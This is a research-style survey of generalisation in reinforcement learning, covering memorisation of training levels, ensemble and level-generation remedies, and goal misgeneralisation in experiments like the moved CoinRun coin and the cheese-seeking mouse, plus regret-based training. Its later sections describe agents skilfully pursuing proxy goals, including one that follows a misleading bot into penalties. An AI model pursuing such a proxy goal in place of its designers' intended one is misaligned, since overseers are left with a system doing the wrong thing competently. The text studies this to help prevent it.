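The house with two doors illustrates both. If the wallpaper has nothing to do with the reward, the agent is missing a fact about the house. It has to look in every new house, and no amount of training will raise its return there above 0.9. If each colour always goes with the same door, the agent in its first blue house is missing a rule. It should look there too, but with a single blue house in the training set, it would have learned the rule and could have earned 1 in every blue house afterwards.

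When the wallpaper means nothing, maximising training return can favour memorising the training houses over looking. When the colour code is real, an agent that knows the code earns 1 in every training house, so memorising the houses gains nothing. Policies that know the code therefore earn the same training return whether they look or guess when they meet a new colour.

A new CoinRun level can pose both problems at once. The player may not know whether a saw is beyond the edge of the screen, or whether an unfamiliar shape in full view is an enemy or part of the scenery. Edging forward can show her whether the saw is there, but to identify the shape she needs either more practice on other levels or a safe way to test it on this one.

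## Which training methods produce policies that generalise better?

The simplest way to improve generalisation is to train on more levels. When no more are available, a training method has to stop the agent from exploiting the specifics of the levels it has. The method can make this harder, for instance by hiding the details that identify a level, or less rewarding, for instance by penalising behaviour that the agent could only have learned from a few particular levels.

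### Weight penalties and covered images

Bertran and colleagues tried several methods on the same 500 CoinRun levels. A penalty on large network weights makes a network less likely to store details that matter on only a few levels. Cutout covers random rectangles of the image during training, so the agent can't rely on any one piece of scenery. Their method, the instance agnostic policy ensemble (IAPE), trains several policies at once.

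| Method | Return on training levels | Return on new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight penalty | 9.74 | 7.47 | 2.27 |
| Weight penalty | 9.56 | 7.49 | 2.07 |
| Weight penalty and Cutout | 9.36 | 7.99 | 1.37 |
| IAPE | 9.54 | 8.23 | 1.31 |
| Unlimited training levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | 0.09 |

IAPE scored about halfway between the unpenalised agent and the agent trained on unlimited levels. It beat Cutout by only 0.24, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.2, so it is uncertain which of the two is better.

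Cutout hides what a level looks like, but an agent with memory can also recognise a level by what happens in it. IAPE is meant to stop the agent from using either clue.

### Ten policies and their average

IAPE first splits the 500 levels into ten subsets of about 50. Each subset should be large enough for a policy to learn the game from it.

All ten policies share one network, which turns the images, actions and rewards so far into a summary of the situation. On top of this network, each subset has one layer for its policy and one for its value estimate, both trained only on the levels in that subset. This is meant to make knowledge of particular levels collect in these small layers, while a weight penalty discourages the shared network from storing it.

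The agent acts on the average of the ten policies, both in training and on new levels:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid b) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{m=1}^{10} \pi_m(a \mid b),$$

where $b$ is the shared summary. Suppose one policy has learned that a running jump is safe at a certain point of a level in its subset, and always jumps there. The other nine have never trained on that level and edge forward. The agent then jumps only 10 per cent of the time. It would complete a memorised route with five such jumps about once in 100,000 attempts, so it hardly ever gets to practise one. If all ten policies favour a jump, the agent still makes it every time.

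Because the average policy chooses the actions, the data don't show directly how well any one of the ten policies would do. IAPE corrects for this with importance weights. When it estimates the value of policy $\pi_m$, it multiplies each reward by

$$w = \prod_j \frac{\pi_m(a_j \mid b_j)}{\bar{\pi}(a_j \mid b_j)},$$

where the product runs over the actions that led to the reward. The policy that always makes the running jump is ten times as likely to jump as the average policy, so the exact weight is 10. Products of such ratios can become huge and make learning erratic, so Bertran and colleagues keep the weight between 0.5 and 2. The successful jump therefore counts for less than it would with an exact correction.

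With exact weights and unlimited training, each policy would still learn the best behaviour for its own subset, whichever policy collected the data. IAPE therefore mainly limits the agent's ability to memorise routes, and leaves much of its incentive to do so.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether the averaging matters by training a similar ensemble in which each policy collected its own data. This ensemble did worse on new levels, and its policies grew less alike. The weights of the IAPE policies had a cosine similarity of about 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Having ten policies therefore does not fully explain IAPE's result, because the other ensemble also had ten.

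IAPE also took 2.73 frames longer than the unpenalised agent to finish the training levels, which fits the idea that it relies less on memorised routes. But the Cutout agent took 3.30 frames longer and scored lower on new levels, so a slower agent does not always generalise better.

### A penalty for disagreement

Ghosh and colleagues designed their method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), for an agent that is unsure which environment it is in. LEEP represents this uncertainty with four versions of the training set, each made by randomly sampling levels from the original set with replacement. With 200 draws from 200 levels, a version contains about 127 different levels on average, some of them more than once.

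A separate network learns to play each version with the standard algorithm PPO. LEEP combines the four policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}.$$

Each policy is trained on its own version of the training set to maximise reward minus a penalty for differing from the combined policy. The penalty is $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over the states that the policy visits.

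Suppose one policy recognises a training maze and always turns left at a junction, while the other three have never trained on that maze and always turn right. The combined policy turns each way half the time, so the first policy incurs a penalty of $\alpha \ln 2$, or about $0.69\alpha$, at that junction. If the first policy turns left because the left path visibly leads to the cheese, the others can learn to do the same from their own mazes, and the penalty disappears. The penalty therefore weakens the incentive to memorise mazes without discouraging skills that all four policies can learn.

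Ghosh and colleagues prove that with a heavy enough penalty, the best combined policy under this kind of objective is also the best single policy for the sampled environments. The proof uses the square root of the divergence, but their practical algorithm omits the square root and uses a penalty weight chosen by trial and error on Maze, so the guarantee does not apply to it directly.

After training on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games, LEEP outscored PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish the two scored about the same, but LEEP's results varied less between runs. The Heist result is hard to interpret, because Keshari found that PPO agents did no better than random play on new Heist levels.

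With only 50 training mazes, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy. LEEP's return did not fall in this way.

Ghosh and colleagues also used Maze and Heist to test which parts of LEEP matter. Four policies without the disagreement penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Averaging the policies instead of taking their maximum also lowered the return on new levels. Distral, which has a similar structure but is meant to help agents solve a given set of tasks, sped up learning on the training levels but did not improve results on new ones.

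A run of 50 million steps took about five hours on four GPUs, one for each policy. Memory limits made it impractical to add more policies.

### How the two ensembles differ

| | IAPE | LEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 10 | 4 |
| Levels per policy | About 50 of 500 | About 127 of 200 |
| Overlap between policies' levels | None | Large |
| Shared parts | Everything below the last layer | None |
| Policy that collects the data | The average policy | Each policy collects its own |
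| Rule for combining policies | Average | Rescaled maximum |

In IAPE, only one policy trains on any given level, so the other nine cannot memorise a route through it. In LEEP, about 16 per cent of the levels are in all four versions of the training set, so the four policies could all memorise the same routes through these levels without being penalised. But each LEEP policy trains on a larger share of the levels, which matters when there are only 200.

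Taking the average favours the actions that most of the policies prefer, while taking the maximum gives weight to any action that at least one policy prefers. Ghosh and colleagues chose the maximum because the best action under uncertainty may be one that most of the policies reject. The maximum also lets a single policy have a large influence. If one of four policies always takes a running jump and the other three never do, the agent jumps half the time under the maximum and a quarter of the time under the average.

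Neither rule is always better. Suppose three policies label a picture "shirt" and one labels it "coat", and the true probabilities of these labels are 0.75 and 0.25. An agent without memory makes an average of one wrong guess under either rule. It would do best by saying "shirt" 63 per cent of the time, which gives an average of 0.87 wrong guesses.

No direct comparison of IAPE and LEEP is available. The experiments used different games and different numbers of levels, so their scores do not show which method is better.

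### Choosing which levels to replay

Changing how often the agent plays each level can also make memorising harder. Garcin and colleagues studied prioritised level replay, which favours levels where the critic's value estimates are inaccurate. Very accurate estimates for a level can be a sign that the critic has memorised it, so the agent plays that level less.

On Procgen, prioritising levels by value error made them harder to identify from the network's features, lowering a classifier's accuracy from 49 to 35 per cent. It also narrowed the generalisation gap and raised scores on new levels in 13 of the 16 games.

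When Garcin and colleagues chose levels directly for being hard to identify, the accuracy fell to 19 per cent, but this method scored lowest on new levels.

Changing the mix of training levels can teach the agent to play that mix instead of the ordinary one. In Miner, prioritising by value error narrowed the generalisation gap as the number of training levels grew, but only because the agent's average score on those levels fell. It still did well on the mix it practised. Replay also cannot add situations that the training set lacks, and *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* notes that the number of training levels limits the benefit of replay.

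### Generating new levels

A generator can supply extra levels, but they have to follow the same rules as the original ones. Garcin and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent that sees only the squares around it searches for a goal. Moss tends to grow near the goal and lava tends to be far from it. They trained a neural network to produce new levels by blending pairs of the 512 training levels. The agent trained first on the original levels, then increasingly on the generated ones.

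On 2,048 new levels, this agent earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method. On levels with nine times the area of the training levels, it solved three times as many as the next best method. Methods that built or edited levels without imitating the originals had small generalisation gaps, but their agents scored poorly on both training and new levels. Many of the levels these methods produced did not follow the pattern of moss and lava.

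In the example of the house with two doors, if the wallpaper really does indicate the correct door, an agent that knows the colour code earns 1 in every house. An agent trained on houses from a generator that places the reward at random would instead learn to look first, which earns only 0.9. If the wallpaper means nothing, the same generator helps, because it breaks the accidental links between wallpaper and reward in the training houses. The generator's designer therefore needs to know, or learn from data, which patterns are real.

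The best source of training levels varies between games. ACCEL, which repeatedly edits levels with high estimated regret, was one of the methods that did poorly in the moss and lava world. But *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that in the puzzle game Sokoban, agents trained with ACCEL solved an average of 65 per cent of 12 hand-designed levels, while agents trained on randomly generated levels solved none.

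### Practising in an imagined game

Sometimes designers have only recordings of play and cannot run the game. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) used a million recorded steps from 200 levels of each of seven Procgen games to train a world model, a network that predicts the next image, the reward and whether the episode ends. The agent then practised entirely inside this model.

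Each imagined episode starts from a recorded moment and lasts 5 to 22 steps. The model uses fresh random noise to generate each image, so the same actions can lead to different results. Both features make it harder for the policy to memorise a route through a whole level. However, a world model that had memorised the 200 levels would mostly reproduce them. Güzel and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the imagined episodes depends on the variety of the recordings.

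In all seven games, their agent did better on new levels than six other methods that learned from recordings. In CoinRun it scored 6.20, while the best of the others, which simply imitated the recorded actions, scored 5.31. The choice of episodes also affected the score. In Maze, the agent scored 3.92 when every imagined episode lasted 15 steps, 4.62 when the length varied, and 5.41 when it also replayed starting points where it had done better than expected.

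In Heist the agent scored 2.91, the best of the seven methods. Keshari's random player scored 3.15 on new Heist levels, so even the best method may have learned nothing useful for new levels, although the two experiments may have used different settings.

Training the world model took about 10 hours on one GPU, and each agent then took about four days. The experiments used 180 GPU-days in total.

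### Calculating nearby contexts

When contexts differ in a physical quantity such as gravity, or in a target such as running speed, researchers can sometimes calculate what would have happened in a slightly different context. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, do this with derivatives. Their method takes a step recorded in the agent's single training context and adjusts the next state and the reward to fit a nearby context. The agent then trains on the adjusted data.

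In a one-dimensional version of one of their tasks, the agent's next position is $s' = s + a + c$, where $s$ is its position, $a$ its action and $c$ the context, and the reward is $s' \times c$. Suppose that it starts at 0 and chooses $a = 1$ in a context with $c = 0.5$. It arrives at 1.5 and earns 0.75. For $c = 0.6$, the method predicts a position of 1.6 and a reward of

$$0.75 + (1.5 \times 0.1) + (0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.95.$$

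The true reward is 0.96. For $c = 0.7$, the method predicts 1.15 and the true reward is 1.19. Doubling the distance from the training context quadruples the error. Chapman and colleagues prove that errors in the agent's value estimates grow at most quadratically with this distance, as long as the rules vary smoothly.

On most tasks, the method did about as well as training on real data from nearby contexts, and better than ordinary training, which uses only one context. For a pendulum with a large target torque, it did much better than training on real nearby data. However, ordinary training worked best for a simulated cheetah when the target speed was above 2.6, and a simulated ant did worse with the method's calculated data than with real data for some directions.

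The method needs no extra simulation, but it requires derivatives of the rules, deterministic outcomes and a context the agent can see. It would not help with Procgen, where levels from neighbouring seeds, such as 217 and 218, may have nothing else in common.

### Why a lower training return can be good news

When the generalising policy has a lower training return than the training-set optimum, an agent that starts close to that optimum has to lose some training return to learn the generalising policy. On CoinRun, Cutout and IAPE both lowered the training return and raised the return on new levels.

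An agent can lose general skill as well as memorised knowledge, so a fall in training return does not prove that a method worked. The weight penalty alone lowered the training return by 0.18 and raised the return on new levels by only 0.02. In the house with two doors, suppose that the wallpaper means nothing and two training houses share each pattern. An agent that always looks and one that always tosses a coin both have a lower training return than the policy that is optimal on the training set, and neither has a generalisation gap. In fresh houses, the agent that looks does better than that policy, and the coin-tosser does worse.

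A method can improve generalisation without lowering training return. LEEP's training return was equal to or higher than PPO's in all four games. An agent that has not yet reached the training-set optimum can improve on training levels and new ones at the same time.

In Keshari's Heist experiment, replacing the standard image network with one that combines details at several scales narrowed the gap between returns on training levels and new levels from 4.47 to 3.41. This is weak evidence of better generalisation. The gap narrowed partly because the training return fell from 7.14 to 6.75, and although the return on new levels rose from 2.67 to 3.34, that is only slightly more than the 3.15 earned by random play.

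The result of such a comparison can also depend on which new levels the testers draw. When Keshari tested the same Heist agents on three random draws of new levels, the difference between the two networks' returns was statistically significant on only some draws. How researchers record scores adds further uncertainty. Of 12 published Procgen programs Keshari examined, 11 test agents on new levels, and six of those 11 report a running average collected during training, which mixes scores from several versions of the policy.

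Some recent comparisons change a task's appearance instead of its layout. For example, the method introduced in *VIGOR* (2026) came first on every task in two sets of simulated robot-control tasks with visual distractions. An agent could do well on such tasks by ignoring the distractions, without learning to handle a new arrangement of platforms or walls.

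## How does this differ from goal misgeneralisation, and how are the two linked?

An agent that has memorised its training levels may fail on a new level because it has not learned how to act there. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent still acts skilfully on the new level but pursues the wrong goal.

### Skilful at the wrong thing

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) defined the problem for reinforcement learning. Suppose a designer trains an agent to maximise a reward $R$, and then some aspect of the environment changes. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent still acts capably but appears to pursue a different objective, $R'$, and so earns little reward.

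Under this definition, an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict its behaviour. The agent's network does not have to represent the goal explicitly. The definition excludes empty goals, such as "do whatever this policy does".

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to all learning systems and added the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do so. Otherwise, they count the failure as a loss of capability.

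One example from Shah and colleagues shows both kinds of failure. An agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. In training, an expert bot often visits them in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent showed goal misgeneralisation. It still steered skilfully round the obstacles, but it followed the bot into repeated penalties and scored far worse than a random policy.

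The agent could observe these penalties, but it carried on. The clothing agent that Ghosh and colleagues trained made a similar mistake when it repeated wrong labels. In both cases, training had given the agent little reason to learn how to recover from that kind of error.

### The moved coin

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun. Koch and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the far right, as in the standard game. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

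In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, and the rest include levels where it died or got stuck. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected the coin in 55.50 per cent. The coin often lies on the way, so an agent can collect it frequently without looking for it. Koch and colleagues scored their agents differently, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

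Shah and colleagues tested this explanation by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as before, which suggests that it had been running into the coin by accident.

In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues also examined the critic's value estimates. These were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. When the experimenters let the character pass through the end wall, it ran through all 114 times it got there, although the critic's value estimate was highest just in front of the wall. The actor had apparently learned to keep moving right and the critic to value reaching the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

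Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, agents ran past the coin to the end of the level only about a third as often as before, and larger shares reduced this further. A small difference in training success was enough to change what most agents learned. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in 41 per cent of the levels where the coin is placed randomly, a 2 per cent share of such levels lowers its success rate in training by only 0.8 percentage points.

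Shah and colleagues found that agents trained on levels with the coin anywhere in the last fifth could find it wherever it was placed, so the extra levels did not have to cover every possible position.

### A loss, a tie and a narrow lead

The intended policy here is the one that does what the designers want wherever they use the agent. In training, it can score lower than another policy, score the same, or score higher by a margin too small for training to detect.

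A generalising policy does worse than an instance-specific one when knowledge of particular instances is useful, as in the two-door example when every training house has its own wallpaper.

It ties when a proxy goal calls for the same behaviour throughout training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this precisely. Write $G_R(\pi, i)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $i$ under the intended goal $R$, and $G_{R'}(\pi, i)$ for its return under the proxy goal $R'$. Level $i$ does not distinguish the goals if

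$$\arg\max_\pi G_{R'}(\pi, i) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi G_R(\pi, i),$$

which means that every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. Such a level gives an agent no reason to stop pursuing the proxy. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy loses return under the intended goal. Others may not lose any, just as an agent running to the end of a level may pick up the coin on its way.

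The intended policy scores only slightly higher than the unintended one when levels that distinguish them are rare. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000, and finding it earns a reward of 1. Ignoring discounting, a mouse that seeks the cheese averages 1, and one that always heads for the corner averages at least 0.999. An algorithm that gets within 0.001 of the best score could produce either mouse, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

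| Intended policy's training return | Example | Effect of maximising training return more precisely | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the training-set optimum | Looking first, when every training house has its own wallpaper | Harmful | More levels, or methods that make memorising harder or less rewarding |
| Equal to that of a policy with a proxy goal | The coin is always at the end | None | Levels where the two goals differ, or other information about the intended goal |
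| Slightly above that of a policy with a proxy goal | The cheese is outside the corner in one maze in 1,000 | Helpful | More weight on the levels where the goals differ, or more precise training |

A small training set can erase the intended policy's narrow lead over a policy that always goes to the corner. If one maze in 1,000 has its cheese outside the corner, a random set of 500 mazes has a 61 per cent chance of containing no such maze, in which case the two policies tie. A set of 10,000 would contain about ten, but the intended policy would still lead by only about 0.001. To widen the lead, the designers have to show the agent these mazes more often.

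Shah and colleagues give an example in which the training data did contain the information the agent needed. In a grid world, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster, and it can collect shields that destroy monsters. They trained an agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present, then let it play for 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, it kept collecting shields and neglected the apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes saw more situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

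When two goals fit the training rewards equally well, someone has to supply the information needed to choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without showing it the rewards. Their proprietary method, ACE, used the images from these levels to construct two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person could then choose between them, which takes a single bit of information. After further training with the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. An agent trained on the average of the two functions, without this choice, collected it in 65.42 per cent.

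### More levels from the same generator

Let $V^{\text{use}}_\pi$ be a policy's expected return in the situations where people will use it. The total drop from its training return is

$$V^I_\pi - V^{\text{use}}_\pi = \left(V^I_\pi - V_\pi\right) + \left(V_\pi - V^{\text{use}}_\pi\right).$$

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which usually shrinks as the training set grows. The second compares new levels from the same generator with the situations where the policy is used. For a given policy, it does not depend on the number of training levels.

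If the generator always puts the cheese in the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner has no generalisation gap, but it could still lose all its reward in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. Training on more mazes from the same generator doesn't fix this, because the cheese is in the corner in those too.

Shah and colleagues trained their agent on almost 100 million CoinRun levels, a thousand times as many as Koch and colleagues used. The agent still typically ignored the coin when they moved it from the end of the level, where it had always been in training. The standard test would not have revealed this. Cobbe and colleagues recorded high scores on new levels, but the coin was at the far right of those levels too, so the scores don't show whether their agents were seeking it.

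The ensemble methods IAPE and LEEP have the same limitation. The coin is at the end of every level in each training subset, so all the policies can learn to run to the end. They would then agree, and LEEP's penalty for disagreement would be zero.

A remedy for poor generalisation can make goal misgeneralisation worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. If the reward model is biased, a better world model helps the agent plan more competently for the wrong goal.

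Koch and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralisation, because agents trained with too little variety tend to memorise simple sequences of actions. An agent trained on a handful of levels may learn only routes, whereas one trained on 100,000 learns to avoid saws and monsters on new levels too. Its goal then matters, because it has skills it can use to pursue the wrong one. Training that prevents memorisation can therefore reveal a proxy goal that the agent's lack of skill had hidden.

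### What new mazes leave undecided

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave their agents a new maze in every training episode, so the agents had no fixed set to memorise. Each maze was 8 by 8 squares and contained a goal object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. If the maze contains no other object, "go to crosses", "go to red things" and "go to any object" all give the same return, however many mazes the agent plays.

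Brown and Young trained 298 agents, some with one goal object and others with two in succession. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on reward. They then tested every agent in 276 environments, one for each pair of objects from a set of 24. Two of the shapes had never appeared in training. In each environment they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first.

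For the 108 agents trained without distractors, they checked whether the choices were consistent. They gave each object a score $V$ for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}.$$

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the data and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time. This figure measures how consistent the agents' preferences were, since the scores came from their own choices rather than their training history.

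The preferences depended on which features stood out to the network. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest. Agents trained on two objects in succession kept some of their preference for the first object's features. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more important, and the agents learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have.

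Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the value of the goal object to a target, and the object's features share the increase. In a simplified version, all features are equally noticeable, their values start at 0 and the target is 4. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 2 each. A red cross is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 each to red and cross.

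| Training order | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If offered a diamond and a cross in a colour not used in training, the first agent would choose the diamond 73 per cent of the time, and the second would choose the cross 73 per cent of the time. Order had a real but small effect in the experiments. A version of the model that ignored order predicted the preferences nearly as well as the full model.

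An agent that prefers a blue cross to a red diamond is not making a mistake, because the reward did not determine which one it should choose. The study therefore shows how many goals training leaves open, not how often agents learn a harmful one. It covers only one type of network and one learning algorithm, with a single run for each agent. Koch and colleagues got the opposite result on colour and shape. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow gem, almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

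*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that training tends to find the simplest goal that works. A simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce it and a search is more likely to find one. This intuition is untested, and one reader suggested in a comment that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more.

### Habits that agents create for themselves

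In CoinRun, a level's background and the coin's position can both predict reward in training but fail to predict it later. The background predicts reward by coincidence, because the training set contains only a few levels with that background, while the coin's position predicts it because the generator always puts the coin in the same place. An agent's own behaviour can also create a misleading link of this kind.

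Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent learns to take an upper path after one signal and a lower path after the other. From then on, its position shows which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal.

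Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which moved the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal, although the signal and the goals had not changed.

The formal definition compares what usually happens with what would happen if someone intervened. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the agent uses. The policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

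$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \ne R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a),$$

or if the same is true of the probabilities of what comes next. The "do" means that someone sets $\Phi(s)$ directly, without regard to how the agent normally gets there. An agent that follows its usual paths always earns 1 at the green goal. If an experimenter places it there, the signal may have been purple, and it may lose 1 instead.

With more training, the PPO agents' return in the icy maze first rose, then fell as they settled on fixed paths. Agents trained with DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, did as well as possible in both mazes when the store held 100,000 steps, but got worse in the icy maze when it held only 10,000. Replacing a fifth of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the decline. Random actions were not enough in another task, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a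 door.

*Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five earlier studies that report evidence of policy confounding. Suau and colleagues point out that the designers planted the misleading correlation in Koch and colleagues' experiments, whereas in policy confounding the agent helps to create it.

These habits resemble both memorised routes and proxy goals. A habit works only while the agent stays on its usual path, as a memorised route does. It also matches the intended behaviour in training, as a proxy goal does, because an agent that goes by its position earns the same return as one that remembers the signal. This makes habits hard to classify. An agent that slips on the ice and then runs straight to the wrong goal could be described as pursuing the goal nearest its path, or as having lost the ability to use the signal. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on how quickly extra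 tuning would restore that ability.

### Is the objective at fault, or what the agent learned?

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The ideal objective describes what the designers want. The design objective is the one they use to build the system. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Outer misalignment is a difference between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a difference between the design and revealed objectives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can occur at once if designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises it in an undesirable way.

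The moved coin is a case of inner misalignment because the reward is correct on every level, but the agent learns to pursue something else. A policy that is optimal on the training levels but fails on new ones is harder to classify.

The designers want a high return on all levels, $V_\pi$, but they train the agent to maximise its return on a particular set of levels, $V^I_\pi$. Even a perfect learning algorithm would therefore produce the training-set optimum, so one can argue that the training objective is at fault. Bertran and colleagues call maximising training return "misaligned" in this sense.

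Koch and colleagues observe that when a reward is wrong, the agent behaves in an unintended way and still scores highly by that reward. A speedrunning policy that lands on a saw in a new level scores nothing, as it should. On this argument, the agent fails because its limited experience taught it something that isn't true of other levels.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as the objective. If the objective includes the set of levels over which training averages the reward, this is an outer alignment problem, but if it is only the reward function, the problem lies in what the agent learned. Even then it need not be goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that dies on the first saw is not competently pursuing any goal. When the intended policy earns less reward in training than another policy, it is more useful for a designer to count the levels as part of the objective, because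 changing the levels or how training uses them would help, while rewriting the reward for the coin or using a better optimiser would not.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Koch and colleagues exclude goals that merely restate a policy, which would rule out describing a speedrunning policy as pursuing the goal "follow my memorised route". In the later version of their paper, they tested a formal way of telling a goal from a restated policy. They compared how well a path through a grid fits an agent seeking some fixed square with how well it fits a simple rule that reacts to the adjacent square.

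They scripted the paths to represent different kinds of failure. The estimated probability that a policy was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for one that always went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that knew a single route and moved at random until it reached that route. The method is practical only in small worlds, because the calculation quickly becomes too large and it is hard to choose a sensible range of possible goals.

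*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, uses a CoinRun agent to illustrate a loss of capability. Changing the contrast of the agent's images can make it fail without giving it a different goal. An agent that relies on memorised knowledge can fail in a similar way on levels it has not seen.

The possible harm also differs. Koch and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can seek out arbitrarily bad situations and becomes more dangerous as its skill grows. Accidents can also be serious, as in their example of a self-driving car that fails to brake. But the agent that followed the misleading bot from sphere to sphere scored so badly because it was skilled enough to keep following. If it had got stuck, as it did when its view was upside down, it would have avoided most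 of the penalties.

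## Can training on regret prevent goal misgeneralisation?

If levels that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one are rare in training, an agent can pursue the proxy and lose almost no average return, even if it earns nothing on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose training the agent to reduce its largest regret on any level, instead of raising its average return.

### Average return and largest regret

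Let $\Lambda$ be the distribution from which training draws its levels. Ordinary training aims for the maximum expected value:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \Lambda}\left[\,G(\pi, i)\,\right].$$

Write $\rho(\pi, i)$ for the regret of policy $\pi$ on level $i$, the best achievable return minus the policy's own. The alternative objective is minimax expected regret:

$$\min_\pi \max_i \; \rho(\pi, i).$$

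In effect, an adversary examines the policy and chooses the level on which the policy has the most regret. Formally, the adversary chooses a distribution over levels, but the average regret over a distribution cannot exceed the regret on its worst level.

Take the mouse that heads for the corner and the mouse that seeks the cheese, again with a reward of 1 and no discounting. Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes, and the first mouse always misses it in those mazes.

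| | Average return, 1% of levels distinguishing | Average return, all levels distinguishing | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Mouse that goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In training, the average returns differ by only 0.01, while the largest regrets differ by 1.

Regret measures how far a policy's return falls below the optimum for that instance, so it allows for differences in difficulty. If a wall cuts the mouse off from the cheese, even the best policy earns 0, so every policy has zero regret and the adversary gains nothing by choosing that maze. An adversary that looked for low returns would choose it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against such adversaries, in most runs about 80 per cent of the mazes the adversaries collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary training mazes. The agents did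 not even learn to solve mazes with the cheese in the corner.

### Two theorems

The first theorem concerns average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. A level distinguishes the goals if some policy that is best for the proxy loses more than $C$ under the intended goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such levels in training and $\beta$ the share in deployment. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best training return that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there.

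We can prove this by choosing a policy for each level. On a distinguishing level, we choose one that is best for the proxy and loses more than $C$. On any other level, we choose any policy that is best for the proxy, which is also best for the intended goal. The agent sees which level it is in, so we can combine these policies into one. In training, the combined policy loses at most 1 on a share $\alpha$ of levels, so it loses at most $\varepsilon$ on average. In use, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of levels.

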